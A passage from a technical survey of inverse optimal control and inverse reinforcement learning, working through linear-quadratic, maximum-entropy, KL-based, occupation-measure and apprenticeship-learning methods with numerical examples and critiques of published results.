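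If the recorded trajectory is only a local minimum of the recovered cost, that cost may still be adequate for describing the recording. It can fail when an engineer reuses it, for example to plan from a new starting point, because the planner may find a lower-cost kind of trajectory that the demonstrator never used. Solving the forward problem again helps only if the solver searches widely enough, since one that starts at the recorded path may stay at the same local minimum. The HJB equation can establish global optimality, but it requires a value function over a whole region, not just along one path.

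Bečanović and colleagues acknowledge that their method may return saddle points or maxima. It never did in their simulations, and they expect recorded human movements to lie close to true minima, which would guide the search. This expectation is plausible for simple reaching movements, but less so for tasks with obstacles or several ways of reaching the goal.

### Linear plants

For a linear plant with a non-negative quadratic state cost and a positive penalty on every input, the total cost is strictly convex in the inputs. Its gradient is zero only at the global minimum, so the first-order conditions are sufficient. The feedback law is also linear, which allows a more direct two-stage method.

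The first stage estimates the gain. If u = −Kx, least squares over the recording gives

K = −(Σ u x')(Σ x x')⁻¹.

The inverse exists only if the recorded states span the whole state space. If the state always moves along one line, the data cannot determine the gain in other directions.

The second stage looks for a cost. For a plant that moves in steps, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the optimality conditions are

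(R + B'PB)K = B'PA,  P = Q + K'RK + (A − BK)'P(A − BK).

With K known, these equations and the sign requirements on P, Q and R form a linear matrix inequality, as in the continuous-time case.

With no deadline and r = 1, the cart's conditions reduce to

q = k²/(1 − k).

The gain of 0.618 from the background example gives q = 1. The formula becomes very sensitive at larger gains. A gain of k = 0.98 gives q = 48 and k = 0.99 gives q = 98, so a one per cent error in the gain roughly doubles the weight. At k = 1.01 the cart slightly overshoots the mark but still converges, yet no permitted cost makes this gain optimal. If the true gain is 0.99, a small estimation error can therefore leave the second stage without a solution.

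Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, deal with this by not requiring an exact match. They set R by hand, search only over costs whose optimal law is stabilising, and choose the one that most nearly satisfies the first equation for the estimated gain. Li and colleagues also compute a best-fit cost when a problem with a deadline has no exact one.

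Nguyen and Dao tested several versions on a model of a power system with three states. With an exact gain estimate, all the versions recovered the expert's gain almost perfectly. When the estimate was off by 2.5, more than the size of the expert's gain (1.83), the exact versions had no solution. The relaxed versions still returned controllers, but with gain errors of 1.6 and 3.0. When the estimate was off by 0.5, one relaxed version came within 0.00002 of the expert's gain, which is hard to explain because the wrong estimate was its only information about the expert. The reported figure may instead be the distance from the estimate.

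### When the plant is unknown

*Model-free* methods do not use the matrices A and B. In Nguyen and Dao's method, the researcher runs experiments on a copy of the plant. For any P, the value of the next state, x⁺'Px⁺, is a quadratic function of the current state and input, and its coefficients contain all the information about the plant that the second stage uses. Noise-free data determine these coefficients if the inputs are varied enough. With three states and one input, a little over ten samples are required.

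The copy may also differ from the expert's plant. For this case, Nguyen and Dao look for a gain that reproduces the expert's closed loop. Such a gain need not be optimal for any standard cost, so they add a cross term between state and input. Their method matched the target gain to within two millionths, while an older method without the cross term missed by 10.8. The close match shows that the method imitates well, but it is hardly evidence about what the expert wanted, because a cross term can make any stabilising gain optimal.

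Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, estimate the plant and the cost together from only one recording of the expert. They estimate the gain first, then turn the rest into a convex problem and prove that their algorithm converges to the solution at a guaranteed rate. On a plant with three states, their algorithm took 0.3 seconds and recovered the gain more accurately than Pontryagin differentiable programming, a general method that improves its guess by gradient steps, which took 98.4 seconds. Its trajectory error was also lower on 72 of 100 random plants. All these recordings were free of noise.

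The plant and cost that this method returns need not be the true ones. Suppose a recording shows u = −3x and dx/dt = −2x. If the plant is dx/dt = ax + bu, the recording establishes only that a − 3b = −2. Each of the following combinations fits, with a cost of qx² + u²:

| a | b | q | Plant without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Unstable |
| 0 | 2/3 | 9 | Stays where it is |
| −1/2 | 1/2 | 15 | Returns to zero |

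The estimated weight on error varies fivefold, depending on how much the plant itself contributes to reducing the error. Yu and colleagues accept this and aim only to find some combination that reproduces the behaviour. That is enough to copy a controller on the same plant, but on a different plant the cost from each row would produce different behaviour.

A deadline can resolve the ambiguity, because the gain then changes over time while the plant stays the same. In the earlier example with a = 1, b = 1 and q = 3, the gain falls from nearly 3 to zero as the deadline approaches. When the gain is 3, the state changes at the rate −2x, so a − 3b = −2. When the gain is 1.5, the rate is −0.5x, so a − 1.5b = −0.5. Solving the two equations gives a = b = 1, and the cost can then be calculated.

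Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, extend this idea to plants with many states and inputs. They assume that the final cost is a known multiple of the running state cost, and they fix the scale of R. To judge how far to trust the result, they compute three numbers from the data, which measure how fully the recordings cover the state space, how much the gain varies, and how clearly behaviour differs between costs. If all three are positive, the recordings determine the plant and the cost, and the estimates converge to the true values even with measurement noise.

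The error bounds grow rapidly as any of the three quantities approaches zero. For instance, if the recordings stop long before the deadline, the gain is almost constant throughout, and a and b are again nearly impossible to separate using the data.

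## Nonlinear stochastic systems

The estimation methods described so far assume that the plant is predictable and that the controller always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose instead that the cart starts two metres from its mark many times and, according to the log, moves one metre towards it on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The controller may be varying its commands, the wheels may be slipping, or the position sensor may be inaccurate. We can't tell which from the log alone, and each explanation requires a different method of estimating the cost.

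With a random plant, the Bellman equation uses E[V(x⁺)], the average value over the possible next states x⁺, as it does for a Markov decision process. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, noise of constant strength adds only a constant to V and leaves the best feedback law unchanged. In other problems the noise usually changes the law. Suppose one move of the cart costs (x⁺)⁴ + u², and slipping adds a Gaussian error of 0.5 metres to the intended position z = x + u. The expected cost is then

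z⁴ + 1.5z² + 0.19 + u².

An observer who overlooked the slipping would conclude that the controller also penalises squared distance. For most nonlinear plants with noise, V has no formula, so even someone who knows the feedback law exactly cannot derive the cost from it algebraically, as they could for LQR.

### Better choices with exponentially higher probability

When the plant is predictable but the agent's choices vary, the observer needs a model of imperfect choice, because an agent that always took the lowest-cost course would not produce the scatter in the observed behaviour. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed such a model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assigns a probability to each whole sequence of decisions, and that probability falls exponentially as cost rises. If two routes differ in cost by 1, the agent takes the lower-cost one about 2.7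 times as often as the other, and if they differ by 3, about 20 times as often.

The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Let φ(τ) be the feature totals along a trajectory τ, and φ̂ their average over the recordings. Many distributions P over trajectories have this average. The principle selects the one with the largest entropy, −Σ P log P, which is the most spread-out distribution that still matches the recorded averages. Attach a multiplier θ to each feature's constraint and a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

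−log P(τ) − 1 − θ'φ(τ) − λ = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(−θ'φ(τ)) / Z(θ),  Z(θ) = Σ exp(−θ'φ(τ)),

where the sum runs over all trajectories. The multipliers act as the weights of a cost. To fit them, the observer maximises the average log-likelihood of the recordings, whose value and gradient are

L(θ) = −θ'φ̂ − log Z(θ),  ∂L/∂θ = E_θ[φ] − φ̂.

Here E_θ is the average under the model. If the model's trajectories use more effort than the recorded ones, the gradient raises the weight on effort. The matrix of second derivatives of L is minus the covariance of the features, so L is concave and a gradient search cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum. At the best weights, the model reproduces the recorded feature averages.

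For one move of the cart from x = 2 with cost q(2 + u)² + ru², the model gives u a normal distribution with mean −2q/(q + r) and variance 1/(2(q + r)). The recorded mean of −1 gives q = r, and the recorded variance of 0.25 makes both weights 1. A standard deviation of 0.25 metres would have made both 4. The scatter thus determines the scale of the weights as well as their ratio, which is all a noise-free recording would give. The scale is meaningful only if the scatter comes from the agent's choices and not from the sensor.

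The difficult part is Z. With 20 possible moves at each of ten steps, the sum has about ten trillion terms. A backward recursion avoids listing them:

V(x) = −log Σ exp(−ℓ(x, u) − V(x⁺)),

with the sum over inputs. This is the Bellman equation with a soft minimum in place of the ordinary one, and the agent chooses u with probability exp(V(x) − ℓ(x, u) − V(x⁺)). The observer has to solve it again for every guess of the weights, just as a bilevel method solves the forward problem again. On a grid, the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

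Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the approach to random plants, having already applied it to drivers' choices of route. With random plants, multiplying exp(−cost) by the probability of the chance events treats good luck as though the agent had chosen it. For example, an agent might choose between a certain cost of 2 and a gamble that costs nothing half the time and 10 otherwise. The gamble costs 5 on average, but this calculation predicts that the agent will accept it 79 per cent of the time, because the lucky outcome dominates the sum. The early model for random plants rested on a heuristic argument, which prompted a later version based on *causal* entropy. That version puts the expected cost in the exponent and predicts that the agent will take the certain option 95 per cent of the time.

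### Linearly solvable problems

*Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) avoids the repeated forward solutions by letting the agent choose the probabilities π(x⁺ | x) of the next state directly. The agent's cost is a state cost ℓ(x) plus the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ π log(π/p), between π and the *passive dynamics* p(x⁺ | x), which describe how the plant behaves without control. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π departs from p.

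Minimising Σ π [log(π/p) + V] over π gives π proportional to p exp(−V), with minimum −log Σ p exp(−V). Writing z = exp(−V) then turns the Bellman equation into a linear one:

z(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)) Σ p(x⁺ | x) z(x⁺).

The inverse problem becomes simple too. Without control, suppose a counter on a row of squares moves left, stays put or moves right with probability one third each. An agent steers it so that from one square it moves right 60 per cent of the time, stays 30 per cent and moves left 10 per cent. Since π is proportional to pz, z on the right, middle and left squares is in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. The value of the left square is therefore log 6, or about 1.79, higher than that of the right one. The linear equation then gives the cost of the middle square as log((1/3)/0.3), or about 0.11. This cost is positive because the counter stays there slightly less often than it would under drift alone.

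Dvijotham and Todorov stress that the policy uniquely determines both the value function and the cost in this framework, which is unusual for an inverse problem. This uniqueness depends on fixing the control cost in advance as the KL divergence. It also requires noise and control to act in the same directions, a physical restriction that Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, describe as the key one. A lane-keeping car satisfies this restriction if gusts only accelerate it sideways, as steering does, but not if a jolt can shift its position directly.

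### Looking only near the recording

Their 2010 method also needs features for the value function, and Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, object that good ones are hard to construct and do not carry over to other tasks. Levine and Koltun kept ordinary cost features and approximated Z instead. Let J(u) be the total cost as a function of the whole input sequence, g its gradient at the recorded inputs, H its matrix of second derivatives there, and d the number of inputs. A second-order expansion of J turns exp(−J) into a Gaussian, whose integral is

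exp(−J(u) + ½g'H⁻¹g) (2π)^(d/2) |H|^(−1/2).

Dividing exp(−J(u)) by this integral gives the approximate log-likelihood

−½g'H⁻¹g + ½ log|H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The first term penalises a nonzero gradient, as a residual method does, but divides it by the curvature. The second favours costs that rise steeply away from the recording. It also makes normalising the weights unnecessary, because log|H| falls to minus infinity as they shrink to zero. On a perfect recording, however, g stays at zero and the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, because perfect consistency corresponds to infinitely large weights.

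The curvature term also excludes maxima. For the robot that drove almost straight into the post, the curvature is −4.4, so Levine and Koltun's method rejects the closeness weight that the residual method accepted. It still accepts the weight for the robot that passed one metre to the left, where the curvature is +4.4, although passing on the right has a lower cost. Levine and Koltun consider it an advantage to accept such locally optimal paths, because people often demonstrate a task well in detail without finding the best overall plan, just as a skilled driver may take every corner perfectly on a slow route.

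The direct calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs. Linearising the plant around the recording makes the time proportional to the recording's length. A search may also begin at weights for which H has the wrong sign and the logarithm is undefined, so Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature with constant curvature and gradually reduce its weight to zero.

Their first test was a navigation task on a plane, with a reward peak surrounded by four pits. When the demonstrations were only locally optimal, a grid-based maximum-entropy method did not converge to the right policy however many examples it had, while the local method did. On a simulated robot arm, the grid method became unworkable beyond two links (four state variables). The running time of Dvijotham and Todorov's method grew exponentially with the number of links, whereas the local method slowed much less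 and the rewards it recovered hardly deteriorated.

They also fitted rewards to sixteen 13-second recordings of people driving a simulated car in different styles. With the reward for aggressive driving, the car averaged 158.1 km/h, almost the same as the person's 158.2. The reward for tailgating matched the person's speed less closely, with an average of 97.5 km/h against 115.3, but the car still spent most of its time close behind other cars, as the person's did.

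Levine and Koltun's method assumes a fixed time horizon and a deterministic plant, so the only randomness is in the agent's choices. The features must also be differentiable, which rules out, for example, a cost that jumps when a car crosses a line.

### A convex estimate for random plants

Garrabé and colleagues allow both the plant and the agent to be random. They begin with a reference distribution q, which describes how a similar plant and controller behave. The agent chooses a policy π(u | x) that minimises the expected state cost plus the KL divergence between its own closed loop and the reference. For the last step, this means minimising

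Σ π(u | x) { log[π(u | x)/q(u | x)] + D(x, u) + E[c(x⁺) | x, u] }.

The sum runs over inputs, c is the state cost, and D is the KL divergence between the next-state distributions of the real and reference plants. The same minimisation as before gives

π(u | x) proportional to q(u | x) exp(−D(x, u) − E[c(x⁺) | x, u]).

At earlier steps, the solution has the same form with c replaced by a cost-to-go, c̄. Working backwards from the deadline,

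c̄(x) = c(x) − log Σ q(u | x) exp(−D(x, u) − E[c̄(x⁺) | x, u]),

where the right-hand side uses the cost-to-go of the following step.

In this model, unlike Dvijotham and Todorov's, the agent chooses only the input, and the state that follows is still random. The expected cost is inside the exponent, so the model does not favour an input just because it could lead to a low cost by luck. The agent also randomises its inputs deliberately, because the KL divergence would heavily penalise a deterministic policy if the reference policy were random.

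The unknowns to estimate are the weights w in the feature-based cost-to-go, w'h(x). (Garrabé and colleagues put a minus sign in front, which only reverses the sign of the weights.) Let q̄ stand for q exp(−D). An observed input û in state x̂ then contributes

E[w'h(x⁺) | x̂, û] + log Σ q̄(u | x̂) exp(−E[w'h(x⁺) | x̂, u])

to the negative log-likelihood. The first term is linear in the weights and the second is convex, so the whole problem is convex even when the plant is nonlinear and the cost is not a convex function of the state. No forward problem has to be solved along the way. With only two possible inputs, the method reduces to logistic regression. If both inputs are equally common in the reference, a single feature averages 1 after one and 3 after the other, and the agent picks the first 88 per cent of the time, the odds are 7.4, or e², and the weight is 1.

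However, convexity does not guarantee a good estimate. In the general version, each time step has its own weights, and a single recording provides only one input per step to estimate them. If some weights favour that input over all others, scaling them up keeps raising its probability, so the likelihood may have no maximum at finite weights. Garrabé and colleagues note that an engineer can constrain the weights. They also give a simpler version in which the cost does not change over time and the agent looks only one step ahead. The cost-to-go is then the cost itself, and all the data contribute to estimating one set of weights.

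Garrabé and colleagues tested this version on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 0.6 metres, held upright by a torque that could change every 0.1 seconds. For the reference, they used a controller on a lighter, shorter pendulum and added noise to its torques. They divided the states into a 50-by-50 grid and the torques into 20 bins. The true cost was θ² + 0.01ω², where θ is the angle and ω its rate of change, but the features were |θ| and |ω|. From 300 data points in one simulation, the method estimated the cost as 3.3|θ| + 2.03|ω|, which gives the angle the larger weight, as in the true cost. A new policy based on this estimate kept the pendulum upright in 20 simulations.

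This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the simulated equations, a torque changes the velocity in the same step but the angle only in the next. The expected |θ| at the end of that first step is therefore the same for every torque, so its weight cancels from the one-step likelihood. The estimate of 3.3 probably comes from errors in the binned probabilities.

The velocity weight is doubtful too. If the pendulum is upright and moving at 1 radian per second, applying full torque with the motion instead of against it raises the true cost by only 0.03. This changes the odds between the two torques by about 3 per cent, whereas the estimated cost changes them by a factor of about 15. The new policy may have succeeded mostly because the reference controller could already balance a similar pendulum.

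### Occupation measures

Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, assume that the agent is exactly optimal and that all the randomness is in the plant. Their method is based on writing the forward problem as a *linear programme*, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints.

In a heated-room example, an hour in a cold room costs c and an hour of heating costs h. With the heater on, the room is always warm an hour later. With the heater off, a cold room stays cold, and a warm room turns cold half the time. The discount factor is γ = 0.5, so each hour's costs count half as much as those of the hour before. The occupant turns the heater on only when the room is cold.

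The *occupation measure* μ(x, u) is the expected number of visits to each combination of state and input, with later visits discounted. If the room starts cold, the occupant's policy gives 1.2 visits to "cold, heater on" and 0.8 to "warm, heater off". The total cost, Σ ℓ(x, u) μ(x, u), is linear in μ and equals 1.2(c + h) in this example. The constraints on μ are also linear. Visits cannot be negative, and the visits to each state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it from the previous hour. Every μ that satisfies these constraints corresponds to some policy, so choosing the best policy amounts to choosing the μ with the lowest total cost.

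The multipliers of the flow constraints turn out to be the values V(x). A policy is optimal if and only if some V makes the gap

ψ(x, u) = ℓ(x, u) + γ E[V(x⁺)] − V(x)

non-negative for every state and input, and zero wherever the policy makes visits. The first condition is the *Bellman inequality*. For the room, setting the gap to zero on the two visited combinations gives V = 1.2(c + h) when cold and 0.4(c + h) when warm. The other two gaps follow.

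| Room and heater | Discounted visits | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, on | 1.2 | 0 |
| Cold, off | 0 | 0.4c − 0.6h |
| Warm, on | 0 | 0.8h − 0.2c |
| Warm, off | 0.8 | 0 |

The occupant's behaviour is therefore optimal whenever a cold hour costs between 1.5 and 4 times as much as an hour of heating.

### From inequalities to an estimator

In the inverse problem, V and the cost weights are both unknown, but the gap is linear in them. Wang and colleagues minimise the average gap over the recorded states and inputs, while requiring the gap to be non-negative everywhere and to total at least 1 over all states and inputs. The second requirement excludes constant costs, which make every behaviour optimal. A solution with zero gap on the data certifies that the recorded behaviour is globally optimal, whereas a zero residual does not.

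With continuous states, V and ψ have infinitely many unknown values, and the inequality must hold at infinitely many points. Wang and colleagues approximate both functions by polynomials. They keep ψ non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares of polynomials, plus further sums of squares multiplied by terms such as (x − x_min)(x_max − x), which are non-negative inside the allowed range. Any polynomial that is strictly positive on the range can be written this way if the squares may have a high enough degree. The resulting problem is convex, and solving it does not require the agent's optimal policy.

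The theory assumes that the observer knows the plant's transition probabilities and the cost's features. The states and inputs must lie in a box, and the recordings must include starting states from every part of it. This coverage allows very short recordings to suffice. The expert must use one deterministic feedback law throughout. A small change of state or input must also change the next-state probabilities only slightly. A deterministic plant fails this last condition because two slightly different inputs lead with certainty to two different states, so the next-state distributions do not overlap.

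Under these assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that their estimator is consistent, meaning that the average gap of the expert's behaviour under the estimated cost converges to zero as the polynomial degrees and the number of recordings grow. If only one set of weights explains the behaviour, apart from a common scale, the estimated weights converge to it. Otherwise, as in the heated room, a range of costs fits the data. The theorem does not give a convergence rate, so an engineer with 100 recordings cannot use it to calculate an error margin.

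They tried the method on three simulated plants. For a linear regulator with noise, they drew 400 sets of cost weights at random and recorded 128 runs of four steps for each. The errors clustered near zero, even though the polynomials had a higher degree than the problem needed. The second plant was a heated object that loses heat by radiation, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. They recorded 32 runs of only two steps for each of 100 random costs, and the errors shrank as the polynomial degree rose.

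The third plant was an inverted pendulum with the cost 100θ² + 10ω² + u². It was made deterministic to violate one of the method's assumptions. With about 100 samples, the relative error in the weights was about 5 per cent for low-degree polynomials and 2 per cent for higher ones. More data did not reduce the error, because the polynomial approximation had become its main source.

### Comparison with behaviour cloning

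*Behaviour cloning* fits a feedback law directly to the recorded states and inputs, usually with a neural network, without estimating a cost. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own method on recordings from a noisy pendulum whose gravity and input terms were 5 per cent stronger than in their model. The recordings began within 2 radians of upright, but the test began at 3 radians, with the pendulum hanging almost straight down. A controller that planned with the estimated cost performed better than the cloned network.

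This supports the usual argument for recovering a cost, that it can guide behaviour in states the expert never visited. But the experiment was a single test run. The planner also had a nearly correct model of the pendulum, which the network did not use, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the cost and how much from the model.

Wang and colleagues also propose combining the two methods by training a network to imitate the expert's inputs while keeping the estimated gap small. This is useful when the estimated cost has several optimal policies and the engineer wants the one the expert uses. They prove that the network's error on the recorded distribution of states converges to zero if the network can represent the expert's law and the training finds the global minimum. The proof doesn't cover states outside that distribution, where cloning performs worst.

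### Noisy measurements

Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, deal with inaccurate sensors. In the polynomial version of the problem, the recordings matter only through their *moments*, the averages of powers and products of the states and inputs. Sensor noise distorts these moments in a predictable way. If y = x + v, with Gaussian noise v of variance σ² that is independent of x, then

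E[y²] = E[x²] + σ²,

E[y⁴] = E[x⁴] + 6σ²E[x²] + 3σ⁴.

The extra σ² is the same kind of bias that pulled the residual estimate for the cart from 1 down to 0.93. An observer who knows the noise distribution can subtract this bias, starting with the lowest powers. The plant model gives further equations that predict the moments of the next state from those of the current state and input. Wang and colleagues combine both sets of equations by weighted least squares (the *generalised method of moments*) and put the corrected moments into the earlier convex problem.

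The 2026 version also relaxes some assumptions while keeping the consistency result. The average of any continuous function of the next state must vary continuously with the current state and input, a condition that deterministic plants with continuous dynamics satisfy. Recordings no longer have to start everywhere in the state space, but they must be long enough to reach every part of it that matters over the infinite horizon.

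In 100 trials on a linear plant, with noise of 0.05 in every reading on a scale from −1 to 1, the average errors in the two state weights were below 0.001, with standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.012. On a version of the temperature plant, the mean error fell to about 0.02 with 512 recordings at all three noise levels tested, up to 0.1. Raising the polynomial degree reduced the error further when data were plentiful but made little difference when they were scarce.

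The correction depends on how well the observer knows the sensor noise. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the observer assumes 0.4, the corrected second moment is still 0.09 square metres too large, and collecting more data will not remove this error.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Where the noise may lie | What the observer must know | What its developers prove | What limits its size |
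|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Koltun | The agent's choices | The plant and differentiable cost features | No convergence result | Number of inputs, cubed, or length of recording if linearised |
| Garrabé and colleagues | The plant and the agent's choices | Plant probabilities, reference behaviour, features of the cost-to-go | The estimation problem is convex | Sums over all inputs and next states |
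| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | The plant | Transition probabilities and cost features | Consistency | Number of polynomial coefficients |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | The plant and the measurements | The same, plus the distribution of the sensor noise | Consistency | Number of polynomial coefficients |

The methods with the strongest guarantees scale worst. A degree-ten polynomial in the states and inputs has 286 coefficients for the pendulum, which has two state variables and one input, but 92,378 for a three-joint robot arm, which has six state variables and three torques. Wang and colleagues list larger systems as future work. Garrabé and colleagues' grid of states would also be far too large for the arm. Of these methods, only Levine and Koltun's is practical for such an arm, but it does not cover random plants.

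Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise maximum-entropy methods for assuming that choices follow an exponential pattern, which may not hold, and for solving the forward problem repeatedly. The second complaint does not apply to the method of Garrabé and colleagues. The first is fair, but assuming exact optimality is also risky. Suppose that the occupant of the heated room thinks a cold hour is three times as bad as an hour of heating, and once forgets to turn on the heater. The recording now includes "cold, heater off", and the linear programme must find a cost that makes the gap zero there as well. Only a ratio of 1.5 does so, because leaving the heater off in a cold hour is then as good as turning it on. The estimate therefore changes from a range of 1.5 to 4 to exactly 1.5. In a maximum-entropy model, the lapse would count as a rare mistake, and its rarity would be evidence that cold hours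 have a high cost.

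## Inverse reinforcement learning and how it relates to inverse optimal control

The maximum-entropy methods of the last section came from machine learning, where the inverse problem reappeared in the late 1990s. Russell (1998) proposed it in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, which listed directions for research but gave no algorithm. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, summarise the task as finding the reward that an agent optimises, given its behaviour over time in varying circumstances, measurements of the information it receives, and a model of its environment. Kalman did not need the second of these, because he assumed that the controller measures every state variable.

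Part of the motivation for inverse reinforcement learning was scientific, since people can watch an animal forage but can't write down its reward. Economists were already doing something similar. *Learning agents for uncertain environments* cites Sargent's 1978 estimates of how firms plan their demand for labour and a 1994 paper by Rust on whether people behave as Bellman's principle predicts. The other motivation was practical. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) attributes to Russell the point that a reward transfers better than a policy. If a cart's wheels start to slip more, its old feedback law may work poorly, but the reward for approaching the mark stays the same.

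### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began where Casti had begun, by describing every reward for which a known policy is optimal. They considered a Markov decision process with finitely many states and a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. Label the actions so that the policy takes action a₁ in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of the next state under a₁, and P_a the same matrix for another action a. The value of following the policy forever satisfies

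V = R + γP₁V,  so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

The inverse exists because γ is less than one.

By the Bellman equation, the policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action, followed by a return to the policy, raises the total from any state. The agent collects the reward of the current state whatever it does, so only the value of the next state matters, and the requirement is P₁V ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives

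(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

If an observer knows the plant and the policy, R is the only unknown in this inequality, and it enters linearly. The gaps in the heated-room example came from the same inequality, but V was also unknown there.

Take two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The agent switches out of state 1 and then stays in state 2. Its own action always leads to state 2 and the alternative always leads to state 1, so both rows of the condition require V₂ ≥ V₁. The values are

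V₂ = R₂/(1 − γ),  V₁ = R₁ + γV₂,

and their difference is V₂ − V₁ = (1 − γ)V₂ − R₁ = R₂ − R₁. The whole condition reduces to R₂ ≥ R₁. The observer learns which state the agent prefers, but not by how much. The discount factor has cancelled, so this behaviour contains no information about the agent's patience either. Equal rewards also satisfy the condition, including a reward of zero everywhere.

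### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell proposed two criteria for selecting one reward from this set. The reward should make the gap in value between the agent's action and the next best action, summed over the states, as large as possible. It should also be simple, which they encouraged by subtracting λ times the sum of the absolute rewards from this total. Limiting the size of each reward stops the gap from growing without limit, and the resulting problem is a linear programme.

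With rewards restricted to [−1, 1], the two-state example reduces to maximising 2(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|). The solution is R₁ = −1 and R₂ = 1 if λ is below 2, and R₁ = R₂ = 0 if λ is above 2.

Adding a third state shows what the penalty is for. Three squares lie in a row, and the agent always moves right, staying on square 3 once it gets there. Its alternative in each square is to move left, which leaves it in place on square 1. With γ = 0.9, the margins add up to 3.8R₃ − 1.8R₂ − 2R₁, and the chosen reward depends on λ as follows.

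| Penalty λ | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in all four rows, and the rows differ by a number that the observer picked. Most people would still call the third row the agent's goal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls the two criteria heuristics and notes that Ng and Russell expected others to be useful too.

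Ng and Russell's second algorithm replaces the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features, so it can handle very large or infinite sets of states. The third works from sampled trajectories when the observer doesn't know the full policy, but Adams and colleagues point out that it still requires the transition probabilities.

In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) extend the linear-programming approach to problems with continuous states and actions, where the expert's policy may be random. The inequality must then hold at infinitely many points, so they check it at a random sample of points and calculate how many are needed for the recovered cost to be nearly correct with a stated probability. The observer can use recordings of the expert and a simulator that draws possible next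 states.

### Copying an expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine to perform a task as well as an expert does, and noticed that this does not require the right reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w'φ(s). The expected total reward of a policy π is then

w'μ(π),  where μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)].

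A policy's total reward depends on the policy only through μ(π), the vector of its discounted feature averages. If an apprentice's averages are within a distance ε of the expert's, its total reward is also within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most one. The true weights are among these, so there is no need to identify them.

In the two-state example, let the features count visits to each state, with γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1. An agent that switches at once and then stays has averages (1, 9), and one that never leaves state 1 has (10, 0). Suppose the expert dithers and has averages (4, 6). An apprentice can match these by tossing a weighted coin at the start. With probability 1/3 it never leaves state 1, and with probability 2/3 it switches at once and then stays. It earns 4R₁ + 6R₂ on average, the same as the expert, for any R₁ and R₂. The expert is optimal only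 if the two rewards are equal, in which case every policy is optimal, so a search for a reward that explains its behaviour would find nothing useful.

The right mixture is usually not obvious, so Abbeel and Ng search for it in rounds. Each round finds the weights under which the expert beats all the apprentice's earlier policies by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. The rounds stop when the margin falls below ε. A designer can then inspect the policies and pick one, or have an algorithm mix them so that the mixture's averages are as close as possible to the expert's.

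Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also bound how many demonstrations are enough. For a problem like their test grid, which was 128 by 128 with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 400,000 demonstrations to come within 5 per cent of the largest possible total with 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case figure, but it shows that a guarantee covering every possible reward can require a lot of demonstrations.

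The weights from the last round are a by-product. Abbeel and Ng say these weights may differ from the expert's, and the comparison by Johnson and colleagues confirmed this.

Some methods copy an expert without using a reward. Behaviour cloning, for example, fits a direct map from states to actions. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, explains that a cloned driver who makes one mistake ends up in a position the expert never visited, where further mistakes are more likely. If the error rate on familiar states is ε, the number of mistakes over T steps can grow like T²ε instead of Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. Bagnell describes a remedy in which the learner drives while the teacher records what it should have done. In a driving game, this cut failures from three or four per lap to almost none.

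One reason to infer a reward is that the plant may change. This is a better reason than cloning's failures, which don't justify it by themselves. Adams and colleagues cite a 2013 comparison by Piot and colleagues in which the methods that estimated a reward did clearly better when the dynamics changed or the reward was simple. When the dynamics stayed the same and the reward was complicated, estimating it only added error.

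### One subject or two

By this time two communities were inferring costs from behaviour under different names, and they still disagree about whether the names refer to different problems. Levine and Koltun open their 2012 paper by describing inverse optimal control as "also known as inverse reinforcement learning". Bagnell also treats them as one subject but prefers to call it inverse optimal control, partly to keep the connection with Kalman and partly because he finds the newer name misleading. In reinforcement learning the plant is unknown, but most work on the inverse problem treats the plant as known, so the problem is the inverse of optimal control.

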